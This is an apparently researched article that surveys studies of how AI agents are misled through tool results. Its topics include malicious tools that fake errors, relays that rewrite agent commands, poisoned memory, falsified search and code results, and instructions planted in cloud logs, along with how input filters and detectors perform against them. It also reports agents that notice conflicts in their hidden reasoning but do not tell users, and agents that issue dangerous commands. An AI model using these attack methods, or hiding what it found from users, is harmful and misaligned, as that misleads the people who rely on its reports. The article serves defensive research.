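| Average | 45.7% | 39.2% | 53.8% | 40.4% | 56.5% |

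A false error message can work because agents are supposed to act on errors. A real error message often explains what to do next, such as supplying a missing argument or logging in first, and a capable agent does that and tries again. The attacker withholds the result the agent needs and presents the harmful instruction as the way to get it, so following the instruction looks like part of the user's task.

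Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A direct test would give the same instruction with and without the error. False errors worked better than impersonation on DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and worse on the other six models.

The 39.2% average also applies only when the agent is already using the attacker's tool. When the agent could choose an honest version instead, false errors succeeded in 14.6% of cases if the malicious tool only had a similar name, and in 30.4% if the attacker praised the tool in its description. Getting the agent to select the tool is therefore an obstacle for the attacker.

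The researchers also planted instructions in documents that a legitimate tool retrieved. The attack succeeded in 20% of cases on average. Five models never followed the planted text, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 75% of cases. Every model's rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each had only about 20 trials.

### Are more capable models easier to deceive?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Apart from GPT-5, the models that completed the most tasks did have the highest overall attack rates. Part of this pattern comes from the test's design, because the harmful tasks also required tool calls, and a model that could not make them properly would look resistant.

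GPT-5 is an exception to the rule, since it completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 but almost never obeyed an impersonated user or a false error. The transfer attack still succeeded in 75.0% of its cases, possibly because a notice that a tool has moved looks more routine than an order to do something new. However, GPT-5 also disclosed the unneeded information in 98.8% of cases when a tool requested it without any transfer, so the second tool's request may have contributed more than the transfer notice.

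Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, found that the effect of model size depends on the attack. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and several open models from the same period, on 200 cases in which they cut an agent's run short and inserted an attack into the last tool response. A language model judged whether each attack had worked.

Attempts to obtain the user's data succeeded in 77.8% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model. Attempts to replace the task succeeded in 9.5% to 51.2%, and attempts to change the agent's output in 7.2% to 37.0%. In each of the three open model families, attempts to replace the task succeeded less often against the larger model, but attempts to change the output succeeded more often. For Qwen2.5, the success rate for changing the output rose from 28.3% with the small model to 37.0% with the large one.

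The attack on the output comes closest to producing a false all-clear. It lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 7.0 percentage points, so a user would often see the task finished and have little reason to doubt the answer. In both studies, though, the attacks relied on getting the agent to follow or comply with something in the response, and neither study measured what happens when a server simply leaves three logins out of a list.

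Zhang and colleagues also tried a detector trained to recognise risky tool use. It lowered the average attack rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 56.5% to 48.9%. All ten models they tested were at least a year old by late 2026, so newer ones may score differently.

### Useful tools with harmful code

A malicious tool can also do damage while returning a correct result. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied tools that contain harmful code. A tool that a user installs can usually open the same files as the agent, including the agent's memory and stored passwords.

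Hu and colleagues had language models write code for 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing passwords, deleting files and delaying responses. They kept a version only if it did the intended harm in a test and differed enough from earlier versions. This gave them 1,300 tools with no useful function. They inserted code from these into 5,727 real tools from public directories, at a point where it would run on every call. The researchers ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harm.

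Making each working example of such a tool with commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cost about one to three cents, and the models' safety training did not prevent it.

Existing scanners did not reliably separate harmful tools from harmless ones. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, missed at least 98% of the altered tools it received for each behaviour. When Hu and colleagues treated a tool as harmful if any of six scanners flagged it, they missed between 0.5% and 21.5% of the altered tools, depending on the behaviour. But the same rule also flagged more than half of the harmless code collections in every category.

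*MalTool* shows that a tool can seem to work normally while its code does harm, but none of its 13 behaviours falsifies the result that the tool returns, so the paper does not test agents with falsified results. Code that falsified a result, for example by leaving certain rows out of a search, might be even harder to spot, because an ordinary filter does the same.

Attackers have published malicious add-ons for agents outside the laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a Koi Research report of 341 malicious "skills", which are packages that give an agent new abilities. We cannot tell from the count whether any of them altered tool results.

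### Relays between the agent and the model

The harness still has to send the result to the model, which usually runs on a provider's computers. Some users connect through a relay, or router, a service that forwards requests to providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Relays may offer lower prices, one account for many models or access from countries that a provider does not serve. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, looked at 25 popular agents and chat programs and found that 23 let users supply their own credentials or a custom address for the model service. That makes relays easy to add, but it is weak evidence of how many people use one.

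The relay can read the messages even though they are encrypted in transit. The harness opens an encrypted connection to the relay, which decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The relay therefore holds every prompt, tool input and tool output in readable form, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The agent cannot tell whether a response is the provider's own or a substitute. One relay may also pass requests to another, and the user chooses only the first.

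A relay operator can remove the three outside logins from the result on its way to the model. The model would then report "no suspicious logins", while the harness's record still contained all 120 lines. Anyone who compared the report with the record would probably conclude that the model had written a careless summary.

The operator can also change the model's command on its way to the harness, for example to print a different day's log. The server would then return a genuine log for the wrong day. When the harness sends the conversation back for the next step, the altered command appears in it as the model's own.

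Luo and colleagues assume that an attacker can replace messages in both directions, but their main experiments alter what the model sends. They changed one field in its response and had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. In a test on real bug fixes for Django, a web framework, the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of cases. The public tests did not check for the security flaw, so a developer would see a working fix and a truthful report that the tests had passed.

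Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 malicious samples. In the crudest version of the attack, the relay replaced the model's whole response with a harmful tool call. In subtler versions, it added the call to the real response, in some cases also rewriting the explanation to match. Without extra safeguards, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0% against every version. A list of permitted actions and a review by another model helped, but neither fully solved the problem.

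The best field evidence comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 paid and 400 free relays. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen relays accessed passwords the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet they had set up for the test.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes a method that appears careful. The researchers ran a coding agent in an isolated environment through each relay and executed the tool calls that came back. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it changed a call to use a command or software package under an attacker's control. One of the nine did this only after 50 requests. Another injected code only when the agent was running without human approval on projects in certain programming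 languages. Short tests would miss both, so the true number could be higher than nine.

The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded relays for large companies, so it does not give a rate for relays in general. Liu and colleagues report relays that rewrote tool calls, but none that rewrote a tool result.

Relays with honest operators can also be vulnerable to attack. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. That traffic included 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which ran commands without asking a person first. Anyone in the researchers' position could have altered what those agents did.

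A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

This is consistent with the earlier finding. If nine in 428 relays inject, a random sample of 20 would contain no injecting relay about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose services with English websites and ordinary payment methods. They sent single, harmless requests, which might not trigger an attack meant for a working agent.

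In the same study, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official service did for identical requests. The relays may have added text to the prompt or counted tokens differently, and the researchers could not tell which.

Together, these studies give strong evidence that a relay can alter an agent's actions and good evidence that a few real ones have done so. The evidence that relays falsify tool results is weaker because it rests on their access, not on observed cases. Some research on defences leaves this possibility out. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, assumes that whatever an agent retrieves arrives without tampering.

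### Notes the agent reads later

Some agents save notes between sessions or search a collection of stored documents. The text they retrieve enters the prompt like any other tool result. An attacker who can write to the notes or the collection once may therefore affect many later sessions, even after losing access.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested attacks on 18 models. In one attack, the researchers hid instructions in a document in the agent's knowledge base. The user behaved normally, and the attacker only had to wait for the agent to retrieve the document. The attack may be harder in practice, because the researchers built the applications themselves and kept the hidden text in one passage to make retrieval more likely.

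A malicious tool can also write to the store. Planting records in an agent's memory or knowledge base is one of the 13 behaviours in *MalTool*. Cisco's scanner for MCP tools missed every altered tool that did this.

A planted note can produce a false all-clear even if the log and the tool result are correct. Suppose an attacker plants a note that the outside address belongs to the company's backup service. The agent may then find all three logins and still report that none is suspicious. Even without an attacker, an agent could mislead itself by inventing the result of a log search and saving it as a finding for the next session.

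## Do agents notice when a result is false?

A false log or search result misleads the administrator only if the agent believes it. In tests published in 2026, agents often accepted plausible false results, even on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. Agents do sometimes doubt a result, much as a careful person might doubt a server log that shows no logins on a working day and look for another record.

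*Tools Fail* (2024), an early study, examined "silent" errors, which are wrong outputs with no error message. It found that models relied too readily on faulty tools, although additions to the prompt could reduce this somewhat.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much an error message affects whether agents notice a bad result. Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and made one tool call go wrong in each run. When the tool returned an explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the reports behind the 58.8% may be unrelated to the wrong value.

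Kraishan pooled all the wrong values, so there is no separate figure for lists with a missing item, which resemble logs with deleted lines. The measure also depends on what the agent wrote after the call, so an agent that noticed the error but wrote nothing counts as having missed it. An agent that remarked on the error could still use the false value.

### How often false content reaches the answer

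Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked at final answers instead. They tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor, which runs programs the model writes. They took a correct result from each tool and changed only the content that mattered to the answer, without adding any instructions for the agent.

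The adoption rate is the share of runs in which false content that reached the agent appears in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

The agents answered 418 factual questions using live web searches. Another model rewrote the search results to remove the correct answer and support a false one. In the main test, the false answer had once been true or was easy to mistake for the right one. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, it was Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office.

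Each sub-agent task was to summarise three papers or novels. The agent received a five-sentence summary of each, in which one main claim was false. One summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

The code executor test had 300 arithmetic problems. If *x* is a number the program printed and *p* is the size of the error in percent, the agent saw

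*x*′ = ± *x* × *r* or ± *x* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

If the true output was 50 and the error was 20%, *r* was 1.2 and the agent saw 60, about 41.7, −60 or about −41.7. Each of the four versions applied to a quarter of the problems. In the main test, *p* ranged from 1 to 100, and small errors were more common than large ones.

The change was the same for every number and every run on a given problem, so rerunning the program gave the same false answer. An agent could have exposed the fault by having the executor print the number 1.

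These are the averages for the 14 models:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the executor's false numbers but 67.7% of the false search answers. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but it adopted the false number 60.2% of the time on those problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate for web search, at 41.1%.

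Agents caught some errors, mostly those that were easy to spot. They adopted 56.3% of false numbers that kept the correct sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of false sums and 57.1% of false logarithms, which are much harder to estimate. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every false logarithm but only half of the false powers, possibly because a logarithm can be negative, whereas a power of a positive number cannot.

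Agents also adopted false search answers less often when the answers were less plausible. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the false results answered an unrelated question, such as giving "11" as the German chancellor, and was 36.9% when they gave invented names or absurd numbers. Checking for plausibility would not help with the edited login log, because its 117 lines all look ordinary.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four larger models on 90 of the questions, with one run per question.

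| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but still high. They are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

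Agents adopted false results most often when they relied on a sub-agent to read a long text for them. In this test, the agent answered a multiple-choice question using the sub-agent's report, in which one decisive sentence was false. The seven models tested had an adoption rate of 94.7% and an override rate of 91.9%. The override rate probably overstates how much real knowledge the agents gave up, because some of their correct answers without the report must have been guesses. Each question had four options, and without the report they chose correctly only 40.3% of the time.

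In another test, six models had to look up a fact with one tool and then use it in a calculation with a second. They got more than 98% of the tasks right when the tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same kind of false content as information from the user, without a tool call. The adoption rate for false arithmetic results was 40.2% when they came from the tool and 1.8% when they came from the user. The source made little difference for the other tools. Adoption of false search answers was 75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user, and adoption of false summaries was 39.0% and 36.7%.

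The experiment changed more than the source of the number, so it does not establish that models trust a program's arithmetic more than a person's. When the number came from the executor, the instructions told the model to use the tool, the model wrote the program itself, and every further run supported the false result. When the number came from the user, the model had no tool and saw the number once.

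The models may have ignored the user's number and done the calculation themselves. That would also explain why their accuracy was 3.2 percentage points lower when the user supplied the correct number than when the executor did. A fairer test would give the model an executor in both cases and vary only who reports the first number. Still, the near-zero adoption rate without a tool suggests that inability to do the arithmetic was not why the models adopted the executor's numbers.

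### Conflicts that the user never hears about

An agent that is unsure about a tool result can still warn the user. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely did this when they adopted false content from web search or the code executor. Of 25,659 such answers, 1,085 (4.2%) included a warning. Two-thirds of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B in web search. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

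Many agents showed signs of doubt before they answered. They often made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. The reasoning that some models write before answering gives more direct evidence, and the researchers could read it in full for two Qwen models. Among the executor runs in which these models adopted a false number, the smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%.

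The triage agent could fail in the same way. It might note in its reasoning that an alert refers to a login that is missing from the log, then report "no suspicious logins". An analyst who read only the report would not learn about the discrepancy.

The Qwen figures somewhat overstate how often the models suspected the tool, because remarks about rounding and formatting also counted as conflicts. The figures also may not apply to other models. GPT-5.4-mini's provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, and only 4.1% of the summaries in such runs mentioned a conflict. The model may have noticed fewer conflicts, or the summaries may have left them out.

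This gap between what a model reasons and what it reports may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan counted remarks in the agent's messages and found that reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without a reasoning step. Yang and colleagues counted wrong answers and found that reasoning lowered the adoption of plausible false results from all three tools in both sizes of Qwen they tested. In the larger model, adoption of false numbers from the executor fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. A reasoning model could spot an error and avoid it without mentioning it to the user.

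### Is it wrong to trust a tool?

One objection to these studies is that trusting a tool is usually right. Developers give agents tools because a model's own knowledge is incomplete and out of date. With correct search results, six of the models in the study by Yang and colleagues answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, far more than models did without a tool. An agent that rejected everything it did not already believe could not learn who won yesterday's election. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that research on automation has long treated both too little and too much reliance on a machine as hazards. If a model does not know the answer and all the search results agree, adopting their answer is reasonable, so a high adoption rate alone does not show poor judgement.

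This objection applies less to the override rate, which covers only questions that the model could already answer. Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading false search results, several named Albert II instead, although the correct answer cannot have changed since their training. Across all questions whose answers never change, the override rate was still 53.9%.

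Deferring to the executor can be sensible even for a model that usually answers correctly on its own, because an agent cannot know in advance which of its answers are right. The models solved 85.3% of the arithmetic problems without the executor. Suppose that a real executor is wrong once in 100 runs, independently of the model's mistakes. Only the model would be right in about 0.9% of cases, and only the executor in about 14.6%. When exactly one of them is right, it would therefore be the model only about one time in 18. A test that falsifies every result would still count deferring to the executor as a failure.

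The argument for deferring to a reliable tool is weaker when the agent has specific evidence against a result, such as a number with an impossible sign. The argument also depends on errors being rare and accidental, but an attacker can target the one result that matters, however reliable the tool has been. Even an agent that defers to the tool can tell the user that its own calculation gave a different number.

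Ordinary tool errors, which nobody planted, seem to be a smaller problem. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to interpret images. When an agent had the right answer before calling a tool and the tool's output was wrong, it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is uncertain because a model labelled the tool outputs, and two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of cases. The task also differs from those of Yang and colleagues. Still, false content written to be believable may well be harder to resist than an ordinary mistake.

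More capable models are not always better at judging tool results. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a model trained on data about linked items. They adopted almost all of its output, and the stronger models adopted more of it, even when they had better alternatives. Yang and colleagues, however, found that larger models generally adopted less of the false content, though not with every tool.

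### When a misleading tool is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether an agent does better with no information from a tool than with misleading information. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the agent loop the same, and varied only what a tool call returned: correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. When the tool returned no evidence, the agent could still call it but had to answer from its own knowledge.

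The main tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, and FEVER, in which the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim. In both, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent needed. A smaller test used word problems and a calculator whose results were about 10% off. HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer, from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

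| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Word problems, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading evidence was worse than none in every case. The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often a tool must mislead before an agent would do better without its evidence. Let *C*, *N* and *M* be the scores with correct, no and misleading evidence, and suppose that a share *q* of tasks receives only misleading evidence while the rest receives only correct evidence. The tool then does more harm than good when

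*q* > (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *M*)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is about 56% on HotpotQA and 45% on the word problems. For GPT-4o it is only 21%, because that model can answer more questions unaided and so gains less from the tool. Few tools in normal use are likely to mislead an agent that often, which supports the view that agents do better on average by trusting them. That average is little help to the administrator, though, if an intruder has falsified only the search for the intruder's own logins.

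Agents could have scored low without believing the false evidence. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the evidence was misleading, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking for something useful. If an agent could stop searching and answer from memory, its score might have dropped less.

Continued deception also did much more harm than a single misleading result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on HotpotQA with correct evidence throughout, 39.1 when the first search misled it but later ones returned correct evidence, and 9.5 when every search returned wrong pages related to the same question. An edited log is like the last case, because it keeps misleading the agent.

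Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail in runs where it used more hedging language in its first step. All the models in this study are old by late 2026, so the scores may not apply to current models.

### What a second check can recover

If only one result is false, the simplest fix is to try again. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents on questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. They altered a tool's result, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store, but left the table unchanged. Task success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks.

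When only the first result was false, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of the tasks correctly in one attempt. When it did each task twice and kept the second answer, it got 100% right. The score was only 90% when the model was given its first answer and told to verify it in the second attempt, perhaps because the first answer influenced the second. A longer checklist raised the score to 97%.

In a controlled follow-up, agents that started over with correct evidence succeeded in all 48 cases, and agents that reviewed their earlier work with correct evidence succeeded in 47. When the new evidence was also false, neither group ever succeeded. Tao and Yin also ran a larger test in which later results could be false too. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent adopted the false answer after a fresh check. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had returned false evidence.

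Zhang and colleagues tried a check outside the model, in which software fetched two results for each search and passed one to the agent only if the two were similar. In their simulation, this blocked all the false evidence, but it improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. When the software rejected the evidence, the agent had to rely on its own knowledge, which was often not enough. The check would also fail against a malicious server that returned the same false text twice.

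### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested several ways to make agents less likely to accept false results. They first tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt: to compare the tool's result with what the agent already knew, to investigate any conflict with a different search or calculation, or to disclose unresolved conflicts to the user. The table shows the share of correct answers when the tool's results are true (accuracy) and the adoption rate when they are false (adoption), averaged over six models.

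| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

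The instruction to compare reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also led agents to reject true information. For example, Qwen3-30B's accuracy on search questions fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to verify hardly reduced accuracy, but its benefit was probably limited because the follow-up searches also returned false answers, as one would expect from Tao and Yin's results. The instruction to disclose barely changed adoption with the sub-agent and the code executor, but it was mainly meant to make agents warn the user, and the adoption rate does not measure warnings.

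Other prompts have helped little. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents their tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. When Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result against what they expected, they detected 59.6% of plausible wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues had similarly found that telling agents not to invent values did not reduce how often they accepted partial data without flagging it.

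Yang and colleagues also labelled the false search results with a source or a reliability rating and told the agents to consider the labels. A "low" reliability label reduced adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, and a "high" label left it at 74.9%. With source labels such as Reuters or Reddit, adoption was between 71.1% and 72.4%. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no clear effect. The researchers did not label correct results, so it is unknown whether labels would make agents less accurate when the results are correct. Labels would also need protection from tampering, because an attacker who controls the tool's whole response could mark a false result as reliable.

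Training gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search tasks and tested them on new questions:

- Training on examples of successful runs lowered accuracy with correct results for all three models. For GPT-OSS-20B it fell by 11.0 percentage points, and adoption of false answers rose by 12.1.
- Training on pairs of responses, with a preference for the one that resisted the false result, reduced adoption by 1.1 to 4.7 points, at a cost of 0.2 to 1.7 points in accuracy.
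- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers barely changed accuracy, but reduced adoption in only one of the three models.

A fourth method, distillation, trains a model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. It cut Gemma-4-12B's accuracy when tool results were correct from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and slightly increased its adoption of false results. The training sets were small (the preference method used 327 pairs), so these experiments do not rule out success with larger ones.

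The last approach, activation steering, changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Yang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models, recorded just after they had read their first result from the code executor. The classifier separated true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. The models therefore contained information that could distinguish the two, but they still adopted the false numbers.

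The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity in the direction associated with false results. A small shift reduced the share of false results that Qwen3-30B adopted from 58% to 45%. It also raised the model's accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%, without lowering its accuracy when the results were correct. The same setting reduced Gemma-4-31B's adoption of false results only from 28% to 25%, and its accuracy with them fell from 17% to 7%. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-30B adopted only 3% of false results, but it answered only 10% of problems correctly when the results were correct.

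These models could solve most of the arithmetic themselves, so they had their own answer to compare with the result. This gave the classifier an advantage that a security agent may lack. A model that has never seen the original log doesn't know about the three missing logins.

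## Why is monitoring the inputs not enough?

Agents often accept false results, so one precaution is input monitoring, which means screening text before the agent reads it. A filter, often a small trained classifier, checks prompts, documents or tool results for hostile instructions. Good filters stop many hidden instructions, but they can do little about the four failures in the login example, because those can happen without the agent reading any hostile text.

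*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes how a filter on tool results intercepts each result before the harness adds it to the prompt and classifies the text with several detectors, from fixed text patterns to trained models. Depending on the operator's policy, the filter then blocks the result, attaches a warning or puts the text in quotation marks so that the model treats it as data. A filter on prompts does the same to the user's message.

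Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, which can leave an agent without the data it needs.

### What filters do stop

The most useful evidence for agents comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which compares 15 detectors. For two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without a language model, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attack text in the simulated data, such as calendar events and product names, and ran the same calls again. Any result that changed counted as an attack the detectors should catch. A third test, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code instead of tool results.

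The table shows, for six of the detectors, the share of attacks each one caught when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
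| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The best detectors therefore stop most of these attacks with few false alarms. However, a good score on one test is weak evidence that a detector will do well on another. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) found PIGuard effective on BIPIA's emails and tables, but PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts.

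Liu concludes that a detector works on text similar in form to its training data. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs was trained on tool results with planted instructions, and it scored highest on both agent tests even though its training data included none of their attacks.

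False alarms can make a filter unusable. At its standard threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. One of the results it flagged only confirmed a password change. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that reads 50 harmless results has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>) of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

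Filters also do well against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that screens both prompts and replies. It caught every attack based on two well-known templates and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts.

Persistence weakens this protection. In a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a detector combined with marks around untrusted text cut the success rate of a single disguised attack from 62.8% to 6.6%. With up to 25 attempts, the attacker always succeeded. The simulation assumes that the defence weakens with each attempt, which helps to explain the 100%, but the attacker doesn't need that assumption to do well. If every attempt had an independent 6.6% chance, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

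1 − (1 − 0.066)<sup>25</sup> ≈ 82%

Liu's attacks did not adapt to the detector either, so the detection rates in the table are upper bounds.

### Failures with no hostile text

When a model invents a log search, its input may contain only the standing instructions and the administrator's question, both harmless. The fault first appears in the model's output, which an input filter doesn't check. Such a filter might catch an instruction that an attacker planted to make an agent invent something, but the inventions that Gurram and Sethi and colleagues measured happened without an attacker.

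False data, by contrast, gets past a filter because it can be identical to genuine data. Suppose that one day the server's log has 120 lines and an intruder deletes the three that record outside logins. On another day, nobody logs in from outside and the server records only the other 117 lines. In the notation used earlier, the true state *s* differs between the two days, but the agent's observation *o* is the same. A filter that reads only *o* must treat both logs the same way, however good its classifier is, so it either blocks the genuine log or passes the edited one.

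Input filters that remove planted instructions can still let false data through. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes a strict defence in which a model extracts only the data the agent needs, in the expected format, and discards everything else. This removes planted instructions, which rarely fit the format of a date or an amount, but not a false count of zero outside logins, which is in the expected format. The false results that Yang and colleagues used contained no instructions for the agent, and agents still adopted many of them.

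An operator could build another filter that checks for missing data, such as a gap in the line numbers or a log much shorter than usual. This would catch some truncated results and careless deletions. But the operator would have to define what a complete log looks like, and an intruder who renumbers the lines would leave no gap.

### Instructions hidden in cloud logs

Input monitoring can miss an instruction planted by an attacker, even though this is where it should be most useful. For example, when an administrator asks an agent about a log that contains such an instruction, a filter on prompts checks the question before the agent fetches the log, so it never scans the hostile text. A filter on results does scan that text, but may miss the instruction if its form differs from the filter's training data.

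*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. Outsiders can plant text in such a system's logs through error messages, without special access. Shah placed 42 test texts, called payloads, in realistic logs, error reports and build records on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Thirty-two contained a planted command, such as one to widen an account's access rights, copy data out or run code from the internet. The other ten were benign controls that described ordinary errors, and some mentioned repairs already made.

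Each of eight models investigated each text five times, for a total of 160 attack runs and 50 control runs per model. The harness intercepted all commands, so none were executed, and ended each run at the first dangerous command. The table shows the results when the instructions allowed the agent to fix problems. The "hijack rate" is the share of runs in which the first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

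| Model | Hijack rate | Any dangerous command, attack runs | Any dangerous command, control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

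Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often in the control runs, which had no attack, as in the attack runs, so its 15.6% figure may mostly reflect a willingness to make risky repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but the planted text still seems to have influenced it, because it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack runs and in none of the control runs.

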